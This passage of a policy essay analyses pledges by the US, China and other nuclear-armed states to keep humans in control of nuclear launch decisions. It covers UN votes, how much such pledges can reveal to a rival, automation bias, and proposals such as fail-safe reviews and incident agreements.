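Biden and Xi's statement covers only the decision itself, so a leader who followed a computer's recommendation without questioning it wouldn't violate the statement. The three Western governments went further in their 2022 paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Their commitment also covers actions critical to "informing" a decision, which could include judging whether a warning is real. But Su and colleagues point out that governments haven't fully spelled out which actions count as critical.

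Section 1638 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The section's policy is that AI shouldn't weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders takes positive human action. This does not bar AI from advising the president. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a stricter bill that would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon.

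In 2024 Pakistan joined France, the United Kingdom and the United States in endorsing a conference document that mentions human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces from India, Israel, North Korea or Russia.

### Russia and the United Nations votes

The closest thing to a Russian position is a December 2024 statement by General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces. Su and colleagues quote him as saying that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical" because the military hadn't fully studied the technology. He added that nuclear weapons need constant human attention. His remarks are reassuring about Russian practice at the time, but the word "currently" makes them a judgement about immature technology rather than a promise to keep humans in control.

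Mexico proposed the 2025 UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems won't initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

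The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

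France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised human control when they voted against the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that the three objected because the text didn't reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia said that nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose.

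None of these objections shows that a government plans to automate launch. But the Western explanation suggests that the three governments want to keep using AI in tasks surrounding the launch decision.

There is no sign that the pledges became binding in 2026. The NPT review conference ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In December the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine of those states boycotted the meeting, WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports. The head of US Strategic Command said in March that AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helps to analyse large amounts of data. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of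 AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the remark as a sign of growing risk, though the remark is compatible with every American pledge.

### What could an opponent learn from a pledge?

A pledge to keep humans in control is informative only if governments that plan to automate launch are less willing to make it than governments that don't. Suppose a rival sees a 10 per cent chance that a government has such plans. If governments with and without plans are equally likely to make the pledge, the rival's estimate should stay at 10 per cent. If every government without plans would make it, but only a third of those with plans would, the estimate should fall to about 3.6 per cent.

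AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi easily agreed to keep humans in control because neither would ever have let AI decide on a launch. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Secret nuclear work might not appear in such requests, but the argument is persuasive. It implies that the statement mostly confirmed what each side already believed. A similar pledge from North Korea, whose law threatens automatic retaliation, would be more surprising and so more informative.

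A pledge to keep humans in control, even if everyone believes it, removes only the fear that a machine will fire by itself. If a rival puts the chance of a nuclear attack during a crisis at 10 per cent, and 1 percentage point of that comes from this fear, the pledge can lower the estimate only to 9 per cent. The pledge might also encourage an enemy considering a strike on the country's leadership, since it confirms that retaliation depends on people who could be killed or cut off.

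### What do the pledges leave open?

Under the Biden–Xi statement, AI could detect a launch, estimate how likely it was to be an attack and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI could influence how leaders interpret warnings and judge an enemy's intentions. The 2022 wording might restrict some of these uses, depending on what "critical" means.

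Targeting is especially easy to overlook because much of it happens before a crisis. American commanders nominate, vet and select targets for nuclear plans in advance. If software helped choose those targets, a president with a few minutes to pick a plan could not realistically check them.

The pledges also don't cover conventional systems near nuclear forces. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by these systems, which Su and colleagues consider a lower standard than the one for nuclear weapons. They cite Australian, British and American tests of AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. The United States could use such software against missile submarines without breaking any pledge of human control, but China might see this as preparation for a disarming strike.

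### Approving a launch and being able to refuse one

"Human in the loop" can mean only that a person has to approve a launch. A stricter definition also requires that the person have enough time and independent information to refuse.

Suppose a false warning of attack reaches a leader in 1 per cent of crises. A leader who sees only the software's conclusion might reject it half the time, leaving a 0.5 per cent risk of a mistaken launch. A leader who can wait for data from a different kind of sensor and question the officers who read it might reject the warning 98 per cent of the time, cutting the risk to 0.02 per cent. Both leaders are in the loop, but the second is 25 times less likely to launch by mistake. These figures are invented, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 are good reasons to think that outside information matters this much.

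In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Someone could approve a launch in that time, but could hardly investigate the warning first. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so a short deadline doesn't force a leader to fire, but it makes restraint depend more on the leader's temperament and prior beliefs than on evidence.

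More time also lets advisers improve on their first ideas. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to fixate on early proposals, and that American officials suggested many of their most dangerous options in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, then dropped them.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative says it is unclear what meaningful human control would mean if leaders relied on AI assessments, or if AI sped up events so much that people needed it to keep up. Automation bias makes the problem worse, because a person who could refuse might not think to.

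A leader who can reject a false warning can also reject a true one. That mistake matters most for a government without a secure second-strike capability.

### Could anyone check, and would the promise last?

Inspectors can count missiles, but a launch system's behaviour depends partly on software that its owner could change after the inspectors left. A government could demonstrate that its system waits for a human order, but no demonstration could rule out a hidden automatic mode. Mennesson and Harjani note that command systems are isolated and opaque by design.

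Governments can still offer partial evidence that they keep humans in control. India has publicly described its command structure, in which only a political council can authorise nuclear use. A government could also let foreign officers watch an exercise in which its staff reject a false warning. Neither would prove that a pledge was true, but both would be harder to fake than a written pledge.

A pledge probably has most of its effect years before a crisis, by discouraging officials from building an automated launch system. But if the system already exists and only needs switching on, a leader who expects a decapitation strike within hours has little reason to worry about breaking the pledge.

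Political support can also fade in calmer times. Biden left office two months after his statement with Xi. Klare reports that the United States supported a broader UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, saying it risked "creating a global governance regime". That reversal didn't undo any promise about nuclear weapons, but it shows how quickly a government's attitude to international rules on AI can change.

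A frightened government could adopt launch on warning or pre-delegate launch authority to its officers without breaking its promise, because both keep a human in the loop. A pledge against automated launch could even make these alternatives more attractive.

### What does it cost to give up automated launch?

Automated launch, like pre-delegation, lowers the risk of a decapitation strike but raises the risk of a mistaken launch. If both events would be equally disastrous, renouncing automated launch makes sense when the increase, in percentage points, is larger than the reduction.

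For a country with well-hidden submarines and many possible successors, d might be 0.1 and m 0.5, so renouncing automated launch would make it safer by 0.4 points. For a country with survivable missiles but a fragile command system, d might be 4 and m 1. Keeping the promise would then make it less safe by 3 points, and it would also lose any coercive value that an automated threat might have. Nobody can measure either number, but a country with secure submarines gains little from automated launch, so the United States, the United Kingdom and France would probably lose little by renouncing it.

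This creates a selection problem, because the governments most willing to make the pledge are likely to be those least tempted to automate. North Korea's silence fits this pattern. Pakistan fits less well because it endorsed human control despite having very little warning time, but the document it endorsed isn't binding.

A joint agreement could be worthwhile even where a promise by one side isn't. If two rivals each have a d of 1.5 and an m of 1, either would be 0.5 points worse off if it alone renounced automated launch. If both gave up their systems, each would lose 1.5 points of deterrence but avoid 2 points of accident risk, one from its own system and one from its rival's.

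Governments would also have less reason to cheat than under many arms control agreements. A government that secretly kept an automated launch system would risk an accident without deterring anyone, though it might still keep one to reassure its own leaders or to reveal in a crisis.

### How would the current proposals calm a crisis?

Operational standards for human control would make it more likely that someone catches a false warning. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* recommends backup systems, manual fallback procedures and regular checks on whether operators rely too much on software. It also suggests exercises in which operators have to recognise that someone has hacked their system.

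A government can adopt such standards without anyone else's agreement, and they reduce the risk of a mistake even if rivals don't believe in them. But rivals will be calmer only if they learn about the standards. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore makes a useful suggestion in calling for cooperative agreements that turn human control into operational safeguards.

Su and colleagues also raise the idea of a shutdown mechanism for AI in nuclear systems. This could stop a malfunction from spreading, but an enemy who learned to trigger it might disable a country's warning system just before an attack. The mechanism would be safer if operators could continue manually after a shutdown.

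Fail-safe reviews look for faults before a crisis can expose them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. Su and colleagues mention an American review in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately, assumptions that may not hold for AI. Governments will probably keep the findings secret because they would show an enemy where to attack, so reviews should do more to reduce the risk of an accident than to ease a rival's fear of one.

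Incident agreements govern behaviour that the other side can see, so nobody has to inspect software. Su and colleagues suggest building on two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The first, in 1972, set rules for encounters at sea, including a ban on ships simulating attacks by aiming weapons at each other. The second, in 1989, covered dangerous military activities, including harmful interference with command networks. A modern version could require uncrewed vessels to keep a set distance from missile submarines. It could also set up a hotline for explaining what an autonomous system had done.

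Such rules would make it easier to tell a malfunction from an attack, since a vehicle that broke them would stand out and its owner would have to explain why. They address the misread moves that caused trouble in RAND's wargame, and they could cover conventional systems that the human-control pledges leave out. But a hotline is of little use when a government has 45 seconds to assess a missile, and an attacker could use the hotline to lie.

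A binding ban on automated launch would prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war without a human decision, and would discourage governments from threatening to hand over that decision. Su and colleagues favour acting now because they believe no autonomous nuclear weapon is yet in operation, and governments usually find it easier to forgo a weapon than to give one up. They add that the ban might have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, to stop governments evading it by relabelling them. Russia would have a reason to refuse if the ban covered Poseidon.

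A ban on machines launching nuclear weapons on their own would not protect against a false warning that a person believes. False warnings and misread moves are also dangers of automation in a crisis, and they have more historical precedent than a machine that fires on its own. Operational standards and incident agreements are therefore likely to do more for crisis stability in the near term, although a ban would be a clearer promise.
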